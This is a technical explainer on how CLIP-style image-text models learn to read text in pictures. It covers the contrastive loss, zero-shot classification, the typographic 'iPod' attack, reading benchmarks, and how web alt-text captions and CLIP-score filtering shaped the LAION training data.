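# How CLIP reads text in images, and what this does to zero-shot classification and retrieval

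## How CLIP compares pictures with words

CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021, classifies a photograph by comparing it with a list of names and choosing the best match. For a plain photograph of an apple, the best match is "apple". Adding a handwritten note with the word "iPod" to the picture changes the best match to "iPod", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

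This trick is called a typographic attack, a name that comes from OpenAI's March 2021 research post *Multimodal neurons*, which notes that the attack requires only pen and paper. It works because CLIP can read words in pictures. OpenAI discovered this ability rather than designing it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, with having "first observed that CLIP was learning to read". Both the ability and the weakness stem from the way CLIP compares pictures with words.

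### Two encoders

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length (512 or 768 numbers in the versions discussed most in later sections). Because the lengths match, any picture and any text can be treated as arrows in the same space and compared by direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which runs from -1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

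The directions get their meaning from training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes a training set of 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Radford, Kim and colleagues searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The list of queries started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The texts are titles, descriptions and comments, most of which were not written to label pictures for a machine.

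Radford and colleagues first tried to train a network to produce each caption word for word. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition with 1,000 categories, this network needed three times as much training as a much simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained, in any order. They then dropped word prediction and trained the model to match each picture with its whole text, which made training a further four times more efficient, approximately. CLIP therefore learns to pick the right caption from many candidates, rather than to write one.

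### The contrastive loss

The crowd is a batch of $N$ pictures with their $N$ texts, and OpenAI used $N = 32{,}768$. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of picture $i$ and $y_j$ the embedding of text $j$, both scaled to length 1, so that the dot product $s_{ij} = x_i \cdot y_j$ is their cosine similarity. Training adjusts both encoders to make the following quantity, the contrastive loss, as small as possible:

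$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The similarity of picture $i$ with its own text is $s_{ii}$, and every $s_{ij}$ with $i \neq j$ is the similarity of a mismatched pair. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for picture $i$ among all $N$ texts. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right picture for text $i$ among all $N$ pictures. A model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of $\log 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect model's loss would approach zero.

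The remaining symbol, $\alpha$, is a positive number that multiplies the similarities before the exponential. Papers often write it as $1/\tau$ and call $\tau$ the temperature. Training also adjusts $\alpha$, which starts at $1/0.07$, about 14. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because training became unstable above that.

It helps to see what the loss does to a single pair. Write $p_{ij}$ for the probability that picture $i$ currently gives to text $j$, and $L_1$ for the half of the loss in which pictures choose texts. Then

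$$\frac{\partial L_1}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{\alpha}{2N}\,(p_{ij} - \delta_{ij}),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 for the true pair and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the similarity of the true pair up, and pushes each wrong pair down in proportion to how plausible the model finds it. Most of the pressure thus comes from near misses, and a larger batch contains more of them. Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Encoder*, doubled the batch from about 32,000 to 64,000 pairs and gained 0.6 points on ImageNet, though the doubling also meant that the model saw twice as many samples in all.

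The loss depends on the two encoders only through the $N \times N$ table of similarities, so it doesn't distinguish between recognizing objects and reading letters. For example, a photograph might show a shop whose sign reads "bakery", with the caption "the old bakery on our street". The image encoder can bring its embedding closer to the caption's by detecting the loaves in the window or the letters on the sign, and the same gain in similarity lowers the loss by the same amount either way. An encoder that uses both cues will usually do better than one that uses only one. Since both cues match the caption, this example gives no evidence about which the encoder should favor when they conflict. That evidence could come only from how people caption images on the web, which they do for other purposes.

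SigLIP, a family of CLIP-like models from Google, uses a loss that treats each of the $N \times N$ combinations as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the text belongs to the picture (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025, *SigLIP 2*). The pairs don't compete inside one fraction as they do in CLIP's loss, but a "yes" based on the sign still counts as much as one based on the bread.

### How a list of labels becomes a classifier

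After training, CLIP can do zero-shot classification, which means sorting pictures into categories it was not specifically trained to classify. It matches each picture against a list of labels, as it matched pictures against a batch of captions during training.

A user first writes down the candidate labels and puts each into a template, usually "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each of the $K$ sentences into an embedding $t_k$. The image encoder turns the picture into an embedding $x$. Cosine similarities, multiplied by the scale $\alpha$ from training, then go through the softmax function, which converts any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

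$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha\, x \cdot t_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} e^{\alpha\, x \cdot t_m}}$$

CLIP predicts the label with the highest $p_k$. Radford and colleagues note that this is an ordinary linear classifier, except that the text encoder generates its weights from the labels instead of fitting them to labelled examples. A user can compute the weights once and reuse them for any number of pictures.

Suppose, for illustration, that the picture of the apple without its note has a similarity of 0.26 with "apple" and 0.23 with "iPod", and that the scale is 100. The scaled scores are then 26 and 23. Because they differ by 3, and $e^3$ is about 20, "apple" gets about twenty times the probability of "iPod", or about 95% against 5%. With the scale of about 14 used at the start of training, the same similarities would have given roughly 61% against 39%. The 95% therefore comes largely from the scale, since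 the similarities differ by only 0.03. A small shift in the picture's embedding towards "iPod" and away from "apple" can reverse the result, and if the two similarities were swapped, "iPod" would get about 95%.

The percentages also depend on the other labels in the list. Adding the label "fruit" with a similarity of 0.25 lowers "apple" to about 71%. The probabilities must add up to 1 however badly the labels fit, so CLIP cannot reject them all. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of research, mentioned a demonstration in which better-worded labels greatly weakened the iPod attack, and took this as a sign that CLIP does register an apple with a piece of paper on it. On that view, the error comes partly from a list that offers only "apple" and "iPod" for a picture containing both a fruit and a word.

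Wording also affects accuracy on clean pictures. Web captions are seldom a single word, and a bare word can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, includes both the crane that lifts loads and the crane that flies. Putting the label into the standard template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings from 80 templates added another 3.5. Radford and colleagues found that quotation marks around the candidate word helped when the task was to recognise text in the picture. CLIP converts its text input to lower case, so "iPod" and "ipod" are the same label. Radford and colleagues' best model matched the 76.2% ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, an older image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs, without using any of those labels.

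Image search uses the same comparison. The system computes the similarity between the user's text and every picture in a collection, then lists the most similar pictures first, which needs no softmax. This similarity is often called a CLIP score, and people also use it to discard badly matched training data or to judge how well a generated image fits its prompt.

### Patches, the class token and attention heads

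OpenAI built five image encoders as ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and three as vision transformers. Nearly all current encoders of this kind are vision transformers, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026).

A vision transformer cuts the picture into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a vector. A model's name includes its patch size. ViT-L/14 is a "large" transformer with patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so it divides an input of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches. ViT-B/32, a smaller "base" model, divides the same input into 49 patches.

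The grid is rather coarse for printed words. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a note that takes up a fifth of the width is about 45 pixels across, which is just over three patches in ViT-L/14 and not quite one and a half in ViT-B/32. The encoder has to recover the whole word from those patches. Higher input resolution gives the same note more patches. OpenAI trained ViT-L/14 for one further round at 336 pixels, which produces 576 patches, and the resulting model was its best. OpenAI's standard preprocessing shrinks the picture until its shorter side fits and then keeps only the central square, so a word near the edge of a wide photograph may never reach the network.

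OpenAI's vision transformers have one position besides the patches, the class token, which starts out as the same vector for every picture. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes, for every position, how much weight to give to every other position, and adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. After the last layer, a linear step brings the class token's vector to the right length, and the result is the picture's embedding. The patch vectors play no further part. Everything the embedding contains about the picture, including the meaning of a written word, must therefore have reached the class token through some attention head, so we can ask which heads carry text.

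SigLIP models have no class token and instead combine the patch vectors at the end with a separate attention layer, a method called attention pooling. Bolya and colleagues also used attention pooling, but kept the class token as one of its inputs because small models did better with the token.

### The main model families

OpenAI published the weights of its models but not the training data. OpenCLIP, an open-source project, trained models the same way on public collections such as LAION-2B, so anyone can inspect the captions they learned from. With MetaCLIP, Meta focused on how to select training pairs, and *Meta CLIP 2* (2025) extends that work to web data from around the world in many languages. Tschannen and colleagues compared several of these families, and the following figures come from their results for "large" models that all divide a picture into 256 patches. COCO is a collection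 of captioned photographs, and the last column gives the share of captions for which the search ranked the right photograph first.

| Model | Trained by | Loss | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | OpenAI | contrastive | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | open-source project | contrastive | 74.0% | 46.1% |
| MetaCLIP L/14 | Meta | contrastive | 79.2% | 55.7% |
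| SigLIP L/16 | Google | sigmoid (yes or no per pair) | 80.5% | 51.2% |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | Google DeepMind | sigmoid, captioning and others | 82.5% | 54.7% |

OpenCLIP scores slightly lower than OpenAI's model in classification but almost ten points higher in retrieval, so the model that does better on one task may not do better on the other.

Newer encoders still compare an image embedding with a text embedding, but some add other kinds of training. SigLIP 2 was trained on a dataset of 10 billion images, with a small attached network, called a decoder, that wrote captions from the patch vectors. Earlier work had found that such a decoder improves text recognition. Google DeepMind used the decoder only during training and left it out of the released model. One variant of SigLIP 2 preserves the proportions of the input picture, because squeezing a page into a square distorts its letters. *TIPSv2*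 (2026) adds training on pictures alone, but still classifies ImageNet photographs by finding the nearest label embedding. Meta's Perception Encoder uses contrastive training throughout. Bolya and colleagues found features suited to reading text in its intermediate layers rather than at its output.

### Reading without transcribing

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts a picture of text into text, so one can check its output letter by letter for wrong, missing or extra characters. CLIP's image encoder instead returns an embedding. Given a picture of the word "spider", CLIP has read the word to the extent that the picture's embedding lies near the embeddings of texts about spiders. To recover the word, someone has to supply candidates and see which one's embedding is closest to the picture's.

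A single unit in CLIP can respond to both a written word and the thing it names, whereas an OCR program must tell the two apart. OpenAI found a unit in one of its ResNet models that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the text "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another unit responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, calls the model's zero-shot OCR performance "mixed" but its "semantic OCR representation" quite useful. To support the second claim, OpenAI used SST-2, a set of sentences labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. It rendered the sentences as images and trained a linear classifier on CLIP's representations of them. The classifier did as well as a basic language model that worked directly from the text but ignored word order. That is a modest standard, and a classifier could meet it by detecting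 a few words such as "dull" or "wonderful" without recovering the sentence.

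## What CLIP can and cannot read

The sentiment test was one of five that Radford and colleagues used to measure how well CLIP reads. They had noticed early in CLIP's development that it was picking up primitive OCR skills, which seemed to improve steadily as the project went on. Three of the tests require CLIP to recognize the characters themselves, while the other two require a judgement that depends on what the text means.

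### Five tests from 2021

MNIST contains single handwritten digits, which the model has to identify as 0 to 9. SVHN contains house numbers from Google Street View and is scored on whole numbers, so one wrong digit makes the answer wrong. IIIT5K contains single words cropped from natural images. In Hateful Memes, the model has to judge whether a meme is hateful. SST-2 tests sentiment with sentences from film reviews, which Radford and colleagues rendered in black on a white square of 448 by 448 pixels.

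| Test | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP | Best published result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |
| SVHN, whole numbers | 51.0 | not reported | 96.4 |
| IIIT5K | 90.0 | not reported | 98.9 |
| Hateful Memes | 63.3 | 77.3 | 78.0 |
| SST-2, as pictures | 67.9 | 80.5 | 97.5 (from typed text) |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, except for Hateful Memes, where the figure is the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a random hateful meme as more hateful than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50.

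A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information they contain. For CLIP's vision transformers, Radford and colleagues used the activations just before the last linear step, which produces the embedding. The probe learns the classes from labelled examples (60,000 for MNIST), so it tests only what the image encoder has learned. Zero-shot classification also requires the text encoder to embed each label text close to the images it describes. On SST-2 the probe scores almost 13 points higher than zero-shot classification, which means the image encoder captures information about sentiment that zero-shot classification with two label texts misses.

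Radford and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on 56 other image models. The best scores among them were 58.6 on Hateful Memes and 59.0 on SST-2. CLIP beat both scores zero-shot. This is good evidence that reading set CLIP apart from earlier image models, since the only useful information in a picture of a typed sentence is the text. MNIST doesn't provide such evidence, because the best of the other models scored 98.9, almost as high as CLIP. A network can apparently tell ten digit shapes apart without having learned to read.

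CLIP's probe came within 0.7 points of the best result on Hateful Memes, even though CLIP had only the picture and the competing systems received each meme's text as typed characters. The evaluation set has only 500 memes, so a gap this small is weak evidence that either approach is better.

### Typed words and handwritten digits

CLIP read text best when it was digitally rendered and consisted mostly of words. Radford and colleagues attribute this to how common such text is in the training data. To check whether handwritten digits were rare, they searched the training set for images resembling those in MNIST and found almost none.

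Logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, gets 92.5% on MNIST, four points more than zero-shot CLIP. It gives each pixel a weight for each digit and adds up the weights, without representing strokes or loops. The comparison is a little unfair to CLIP, because the pixel classifier was trained on labelled digits and zero-shot CLIP was not. With the same labels, CLIP's features reach 99.2%. But a person who can read doesn't need labelled MNIST examples either, and Radford and colleagues take the zero-shot result as a sign that CLIP does little to solve the old problem of networks failing on unfamiliar data. They think CLIP mostly avoids the problem by training on so much data that few pictures are unfamiliar.

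Handwriting itself is probably not what makes MNIST hard for CLIP, since the note that led it to classify an apple as an iPod was handwritten. MNIST digits are unusual because they are isolated white strokes on black, in images 28 pixels wide that CLIP's preprocessing enlarges about twelvefold for the 336-pixel model. A lone digit is also a poor subject for a caption, and a web caption may contain a "7" for many reasons other than the picture showing a 7.

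CLIP did even worse on house numbers, scoring 51%, well below any published result. When Radford and colleagues inspected the errors, CLIP seemed to struggle with repeated characters and with the blur and low resolution of the photographs. An encoder would likely have trouble with repeats if it registered which digits are present more reliably than how many there are or where they appear.

### Choosing a word and transcribing one

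The 90% on IIIT5K seems inconsistent with these results. It is about the same as the 89.6% of a specialised system from 2014, and the words come from natural images, not from a word processor. The score is high partly because zero-shot CLIP only has to choose from a list. The label "1k" on this score usually means a version of the test that supplies 1,000 candidate words with each picture.

Identifying a word from a list of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Identifying an arbitrary string of six letters takes about 28 bits, since there are $26^6$, or about 309 million, possibilities. An encoder that has captured only a word's first letter, ending and rough length may therefore be able to identify it from the list but not transcribe it.

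Zero-shot CLIP also chooses house numbers from a list, but partial reading helps much less with them than with words. Changing one digit in a house number produces another house number, whereas changing one letter in a word usually produces a string that is not in the list. If a model read each digit of a three-digit number correctly 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole number right only $0.8^3$, or 51%, of the time. So a score of 51% is compatible with fairly good recognition of single digits.

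CLIP's training does little to reward exact spelling. Few of the 32,767 wrong captions in a batch will differ from the right one by a single digit or letter, so approximate spelling is nearly always enough to pick out the right caption.

### Words as pictures

Goh and colleagues examined how CLIP represents a word once it has read it. They drew single words as black text on a white background, put the pictures through the image encoder and recorded the activations. All such pictures look much alike, and the raw activations reflect this: "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a cosine similarity of about 0.98. To remove what the pictures share, Goh and colleagues subtracted the average over a set $W$ of 10,000 English words:

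$$v(w) = f(\text{picture of } w) - \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{u \in W} f(\text{picture of } u)$$

Here $f$ stands for the image encoder's activations. They called $v(w)$ an image-based word embedding. Computing it doesn't involve the text encoder, so the image encoder must have extracted any information in $v(w)$ about the word's meaning from the shapes of the letters.

They then listed the words whose vectors were closest to a given word's vector and compared them with the word's neighbours in an older embedding trained only on text.

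| Word | Some neighbours, learned from text alone | Some neighbours, from CLIP's image encoder |
|---|---|---|
| France | Austria, Belgium, Germany, Italy | French, Francis, Paris, Les, Pairs, Notre |
| Jesus | God, Sati, Christ, Satan | Christ, God, Bible, Praise, Gospel |
| xbox | Amiga, Playstation, Msx, Ipod | Gaming, Nintendo, Console, Box, Lightbox |

Most of CLIP's neighbours for a word are related to it in meaning. Comparing letter shapes would not produce this, since "xbox" and "Nintendo" have few letters in common. The older embedding, which learns from sentences, puts "France" next to words that could replace it, such as "Belgium", while CLIP puts it next to words that might appear in the same picture or caption, such as "Paris". Other neighbours seem to be there because of their spelling. "Francis" looks like "France", "Lightbox" looks like "xbox", and "Pairs" has the letters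 of "Paris" in a different order, a confusion that fits CLIP's trouble with house numbers.

The vectors also reflect prejudices in the captions. After the subtraction, the vector for "Terrorist" was closest to "Muslims" (0.52), excluding words that contain "terror".

Some units in CLIP respond to spelling rather than meaning. One detects the ending "-ing" in different font sizes and when the text is rotated. Its response falls roughly with Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Goh and colleagues suspect that these units help CLIP represent words it cannot fully read.

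Information about a word's spelling can interfere with information about its meaning. In word embeddings learned from text, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". The same arithmetic sometimes works with CLIP's embeddings of pictures of these words, but only after researchers switch off the spelling units. A unit that responds to "-ing" could distort the result, because "king" ends in those letters.

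### Other languages and other scripts

OpenAI filtered CLIP's training data for English, yet Goh and colleagues found that many of its units also respond to words in other European languages. A unit for positive sentiment responded to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias". It also responded to "Congratulations" and its Indonesian equivalent, "Selamat", so these responses are not limited to languages closely related to English.

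CLIP's ability to read seemed to be limited to the Latin alphabet. It could recognise writing as Arabic, Chinese or Japanese, and units for the corresponding parts of the world became active. But Goh and colleagues found no word in a non-Latin script that the model mapped to its meaning.

They offered two explanations without deciding between them. More text in Latin-alphabet languages may have passed through the English filter, or a language may be easier to learn from little data when the model already knows its letters. They also looked for examples rather than testing a fixed list of words, so they could have missed a weak ability.

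### Long words and long strings

Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test with typed words in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*. They collected the most frequent words and two-word sequences in web captions, up to 400,000 of each, and drew them on blank backgrounds in four combinations of black, white and grey. They then used the ViT-B/32 models of OpenAI and OpenCLIP to compute the similarity between each picture and the same words entered as text.

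OpenAI's model gave an average similarity of 0.317 between a word and an image of that word on a blank background. This is about the same as the similarity it gives between an ordinary, text-free web photograph and its caption (0.322, in a collection that excludes pairs below 0.28). OpenCLIP averaged 0.368 for words and their images, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that it has a stronger bias toward text. The two models' averages may not be directly comparable, though, because models can score equally good matches differently.

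Longer words scored higher than short ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that the text encoder's tokenizer, which splits text into known fragments, makes long words more distinctive. A short word such as "on" can also accompany almost any picture, so its text embedding is unlikely to be close to that of a picture of those two letters. Rare words scored slightly higher than common ones, perhaps because they tend to be longer.

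For two-word strings, the similarity gradually fell once the text became very long. Lin and colleagues suggest that CLIP may recognize text word by word rather than as a whole string, but limited resolution could also explain the drop. ViT-B/32 divides an image into only seven patches across. If a 20-character string is on one line, each patch holds almost three letters, and the encoder may fail to resolve them. Swapping the two words would be a more direct test, because the similarity should barely change if CLIP recognizes each word separately.

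Lin and colleagues found that in web images, a larger area of matching text did not usually go with a higher CLIP score, and that even small text could dominate the score. They suggest that the text's content and the input resolution may matter more than its size.

### Newer encoders

All these results are for models from 2021 and 2022. The closest equivalent for 2025 encoders is retrieval on TextCaps, a set of photographs whose captions draw on the text in the scene. The encoder has to find the right caption for each photograph. Bolya and colleagues ran this test on several models, once with the normal photographs and once with mirror images.

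| Encoder | Input width in pixels | TextCaps | TextCaps, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 224 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Perception Encoder B | 224 | 72.3 | 71.9 |
| InternVL-C | 224 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| SigLIP 2 L/16 | 384 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Perception Encoder L | 336 | 78.5 | 78.3 |
| SigLIP 2 g | 384 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Perception Encoder G | 448 | 78.8 | 78.7 |

Resolution seems to matter more here than network size. InternVL-C, an open model with 5.5 billion parameters, is roughly 50 times as large as the two base models but does no better than they do at the same 224-pixel resolution. It is not a weak model in general, since it beats the much smaller SigLIP 2 L/16 by 74.9 to 71.4 on COCO, where captions describe ordinary scenes. The training data also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

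Mirroring lowers scores surprisingly little. Perception Encoder loses at most 0.4 points, and its training included mirrored pictures. Bolya and colleagues conclude that this kind of training does not hurt OCR. Reading does contribute to TextCaps scores, as an experiment by Lin and colleagues shows. They trained BLIP, a related model that can also write captions, on 3 million web pairs and then fine-tuned it for retrieval. When they left out every picture that contained text, its TextCaps score fell from 72.5 to 48.7, while its COCO score rose by a point. These encoders can therefore probably make use of mirrored words, which would explain the small loss from mirroring. The comparison by Bolya and colleagues leaves out OpenAI's 2021 models, so it does not measure progress since then. This kind of retrieval also does not test whether a model can read house numbers or exact spelling.

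Tschannen and colleagues looked at shape as well as resolution. NaFlex, the SigLIP 2 variant that preserves a picture's proportions, resizes the picture so that both sides are multiples of the patch size and the number of patches stays within a chosen limit. With a limit of 256 patches, a sheet of A4 paper could become a grid of 19 by 13, which changes its proportions by about 3%. The standard model turns the same sheet into a 16 by 16 square, which stretches the letters sideways by 41%.

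The SigLIP 2 paper compares NaFlex with the standard model on ordinary photographs and on four collections of text-heavy images, including figures from scientific papers and screens of mobile apps. NaFlex did better on most of the tests, especially at low resolution, where distortion does the most harm. On ordinary photographs, the base-sized standard model did better. Higher resolution also helps little with such photographs. Going from 256 to 1,024 patches raised the text-to-image score of SigLIP 2 L/16 on COCO from 54.7 to only 55.2.

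The finding about scripts is the one most likely to be out of date for newer models. SigLIP 2's training data cover 109 languages, and 10% of the training pairs come from non-English web pages. Training on Japanese signs paired with Japanese captions rewards a model for reading Japanese, just as OpenAI's training data rewarded its models for reading English. On a test with captions in 36 languages, SigLIP 2 L/16 found the right photograph 46.5% of the time, compared with 30.9% for its predecessor. But those captions describe what the photographs show, so the gain demonstrates that the text encoder understands more languages. Testing whether the image encoder can read a word in Arabic or Chinese would take something like the rendered words used by Goh and colleagues.

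### Turning CLIP into a text recogniser

To transcribe text exactly, CLIP needs an added decoder that outputs characters. CLIP4STR, a recogniser for text in photographs, adds two decoders to CLIP's image and text encoders and trains the system on pictures of words paired with their transcriptions. The first decoder predicts the text from the image features. The second revises that prediction using CLIP's text encoder, which can favour a real word over a similar but meaningless string. The system does not need a list of candidates, and its training penalises every wrong letter, unlike CLIP's contrastive loss.

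A language model can also generate text from an image encoder's output. Bolya and colleagues further trained their encoder with a language model, then combined the encoder with an 8-billion-parameter language model. This system scored 94.6 on DocVQA, a test of questions about scanned documents. A language model used this way works from the vectors of individual image patches, which preserve far more of a page than the single embedding that CLIP compares with a caption.

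## How CLIP learned to read from web captions

CLIP learned to read without being given transcriptions of the text in its training pictures, because many captions repeat that text. Suppose a book cover has the title "The Great Derangement" and its caption is "The Great Derangement by Amitav Ghosh". A network that reads the title can pick this caption out of 32,768 candidates without recognizing anything else on the cover. The artwork alone would help much less, since many titles could go with the same drawing.

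A network doesn't need to read in this way to predict object labels. ImageNet has a category for book jackets, but a network can recognize one without reading its title. Radford and colleagues note that networks trained on ImageNet develop features that respond to the presence of text, but these are too coarse for reading it.

Captions in the public training collections are mostly alt text, the description a web page stores with a picture for screen readers or in case the picture fails to load. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) points out that many site owners write alt text for search engines instead. A shop selling a mug with a slogan has good reason to include the slogan, because customers may search for it. Real examples include "Best Sheep Trainer Alive Frosted Glass Mug" and "Flute is my super power Tote Bag".

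### Counting parrot captions

Lin and colleagues call a caption a "parrot caption" if it repeats at least one word visible in its image. They counted these captions in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion English image-caption pairs used to train OpenCLIP. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for the original CLIP, because its training data is unpublished.

They ran a text-spotting program, DeepSolo, on every picture to locate and transcribe the text. If $C$ is the set of words in the caption and $O$ is the set of words the program read in the picture, the overlap rate is

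$$r = \frac{|C \cap O|}{|C|}$$

The mug's slogan makes up four of the seven words in its caption, so $r$ is 57%. Because the program sometimes misreads a letter, Lin and colleagues also calculated a fuzzy rate, which uses Levenshtein distance to accept near matches.

| LAION-2B | All pictures | Pictures with text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pictures | 1,985 million | 1,084 million (54.6%) |
| Caption repeats at least one word | 33.4% | 61.2% |
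| Average share of caption words in the picture, exact match | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| The same, fuzzy match | 30.5% | 55.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, over 90% of captions share a word with the picture, but the paper's own counts give about 61% (664 million parrot captions among 1,084 million pictures with text).

Exact matching misses words that DeepSolo misread, and DeepSolo does poorly on the roughly 2% of pictures with more than 100 words. Fuzzy matching can pair unrelated short words such as "car" and "cat". The true overlap probably lies between the two rates. Requiring only one shared word is also a weak criterion, since that word may be "the".

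A smaller count by hand helps here. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 random LAION pairs by what in the picture matched the caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Objects or scene, no text in the picture | 46.7% |
| Objects or scene, with unrelated text such as a website name | 9.8% |
| Both the text and the objects or scene | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
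| Nothing | 3.7% |

Text in the picture therefore matched the caption in about 40% of the pairs. This is slightly above the 33% that Lin and colleagues found by exact matching, as expected if the program missed some words. The 20.7% matters most for learning to read, because in those pairs a network has little besides the text to help it find the right caption. With 500 pairs, the sampling error on the 20.7% is about 3.5 points either way.

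CLIP models do seem to use text in pictures to match them with captions. In *Less is More*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models at Apple on 1.1 billion image-caption pairs that included no LAION data. About 40% of the pictures contained text. After training, the contrastive loss was lower on ordinary batches than on batches without any text, so pairs with text were easier to match. They then trained another model on the same pairs with all detected text blurred beyond recognition, and this model found ordinary batches harder than batches without text. Since the blurring left the captions and the rest of each picture unchanged, legible text must have made those pairs easy to match for the models trained without blurring.

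### Painting out the text

Lin and colleagues also measured how much the text in images contributes to a trained model's scores. They painted over the text in LAION images by filling each text area from the colors at its edges. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model to compare each image's score with the same caption before and after the change.

Painting over part of a picture can lower its score for reasons unrelated to reading, because it destroys detail and leaves smudges that rarely occur in training pictures. To control for this, Lin and colleagues painted over areas that matched the shape and position of text in a different picture.

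| Picture | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No text to begin with | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted out | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words repeated in the caption painted out | 0.299 |
| Control for repeated words | 0.334 |

Painting out all text lowered the mean similarity by 0.038, while the control lowered it by 0.010. Damage to the picture therefore explains about a quarter of the fall, and the text probably explains most of the remaining 0.029. This is a large effect because CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so a loss of 0.029 cuts the odds of the right caption over another caption whose similarity stays the same by a factor of about 17.

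Painting out only the words that also appear in the caption had almost the same effect as painting out all the text, although it altered less of the picture. The score seems to depend on whether the printed words match the caption, and hardly at all on other text in the image.

The control isn't perfect. Text on a product usually sits in the middle of the product, so painting out a wine label also hides part of the bottle, whereas a randomly placed area may cover only blank wall. This would make the effect of reading look larger than it is. The random areas must also sometimes cover text, which could make the effect look smaller. Some pictures scored higher once their text was painted out, presumably because the text had nothing to do with the caption.

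### How CLIP selected data for its successors

The LAION project used a CLIP model to select the pairs in LAION-2B, so they are not a random sample of the web. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the project collected pictures and alt text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After dropping very short texts and very small files, the project used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to compute a CLIP score for each pair, then discarded English pairs below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This step removed about 90% of 50 billion candidates. LAION's earlier, smaller collection, *LAION-400M* (2021), had a stricter threshold of 0.3, which its builders chose by looking at examples.

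LAION thus used a model that could already read to select training data for the next models. For example, suppose two pictures of mugs each have a similarity of 0.26 to their captions based on the mug alone. If one mug carries a slogan that its caption repeats, and reading adds 0.03, that pair scores 0.29 and stays in the collection, while the plain mug's pair is removed. The OpenCLIP models were then trained on the remaining pairs. Hong and colleagues point out that the LAION data imitate OpenAI's training set but still depend on OpenAI's model as a filter. Meta avoided this dependence with MetaCLIP by reconstructing OpenAI's list of search queries instead.

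People use the filter because it works on raw web data. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for methods of selecting training pairs, compares CLIP-score filters with no filtering. Maini and colleagues report that, on its pool of 128 million pairs, ImageNet accuracy was 17.6% without a filter and 27.3% when training used only the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. Filtering a second time doesn't seem to help. When they kept only the better-scoring half of LAION data, which had already passed such a filter, accuracy fell slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7%.

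The filter cannot be the source of the ability to read, though, because OpenAI's CLIP learned to read before LAION existed. Ordinary web captions are evidently enough to teach a model to read. Lin and colleagues also ran their typed-word test on a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered DataComp pairs, and its average similarity was 0.338, between those of OpenAI's model (0.317) and OpenCLIP (0.368).

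It is harder to tell directly how much the filter adds, because Lin and colleagues counted parrot captions only in pairs that had passed it. They also examined two other collections. Conceptual 12M (CC12M) selects pairs by fixed rules, without CLIP. Multimodal C4 (MMC4) uses CLIP to place pictures beside fitting passages in long web texts.

| Collection | Role of CLIP | Pictures with text | Caption words in picture, exact | Fuzzy |
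|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | removes pairs with low scores | 54.6% | 15.4% | 30.5% |
| CC12M | none | 37.1% | 6.2% | 15.9% |
| MMC4 | matches pictures to passages | 50.2% | 2.9% | 15.7% |

The fuzzy rates for CC12M and MMC4 differ from the published 16.75% and 5.75% because, for each collection, two entries in the published table were probably switched by mistake. A picture without text has an overlap of zero, so the average for all pictures must equal the average for pictures with text multiplied by the share of pictures with text. The LAION-2B figures satisfy this exactly, but the CC12M and MMC4 figures do so only if the two entries are swapped.

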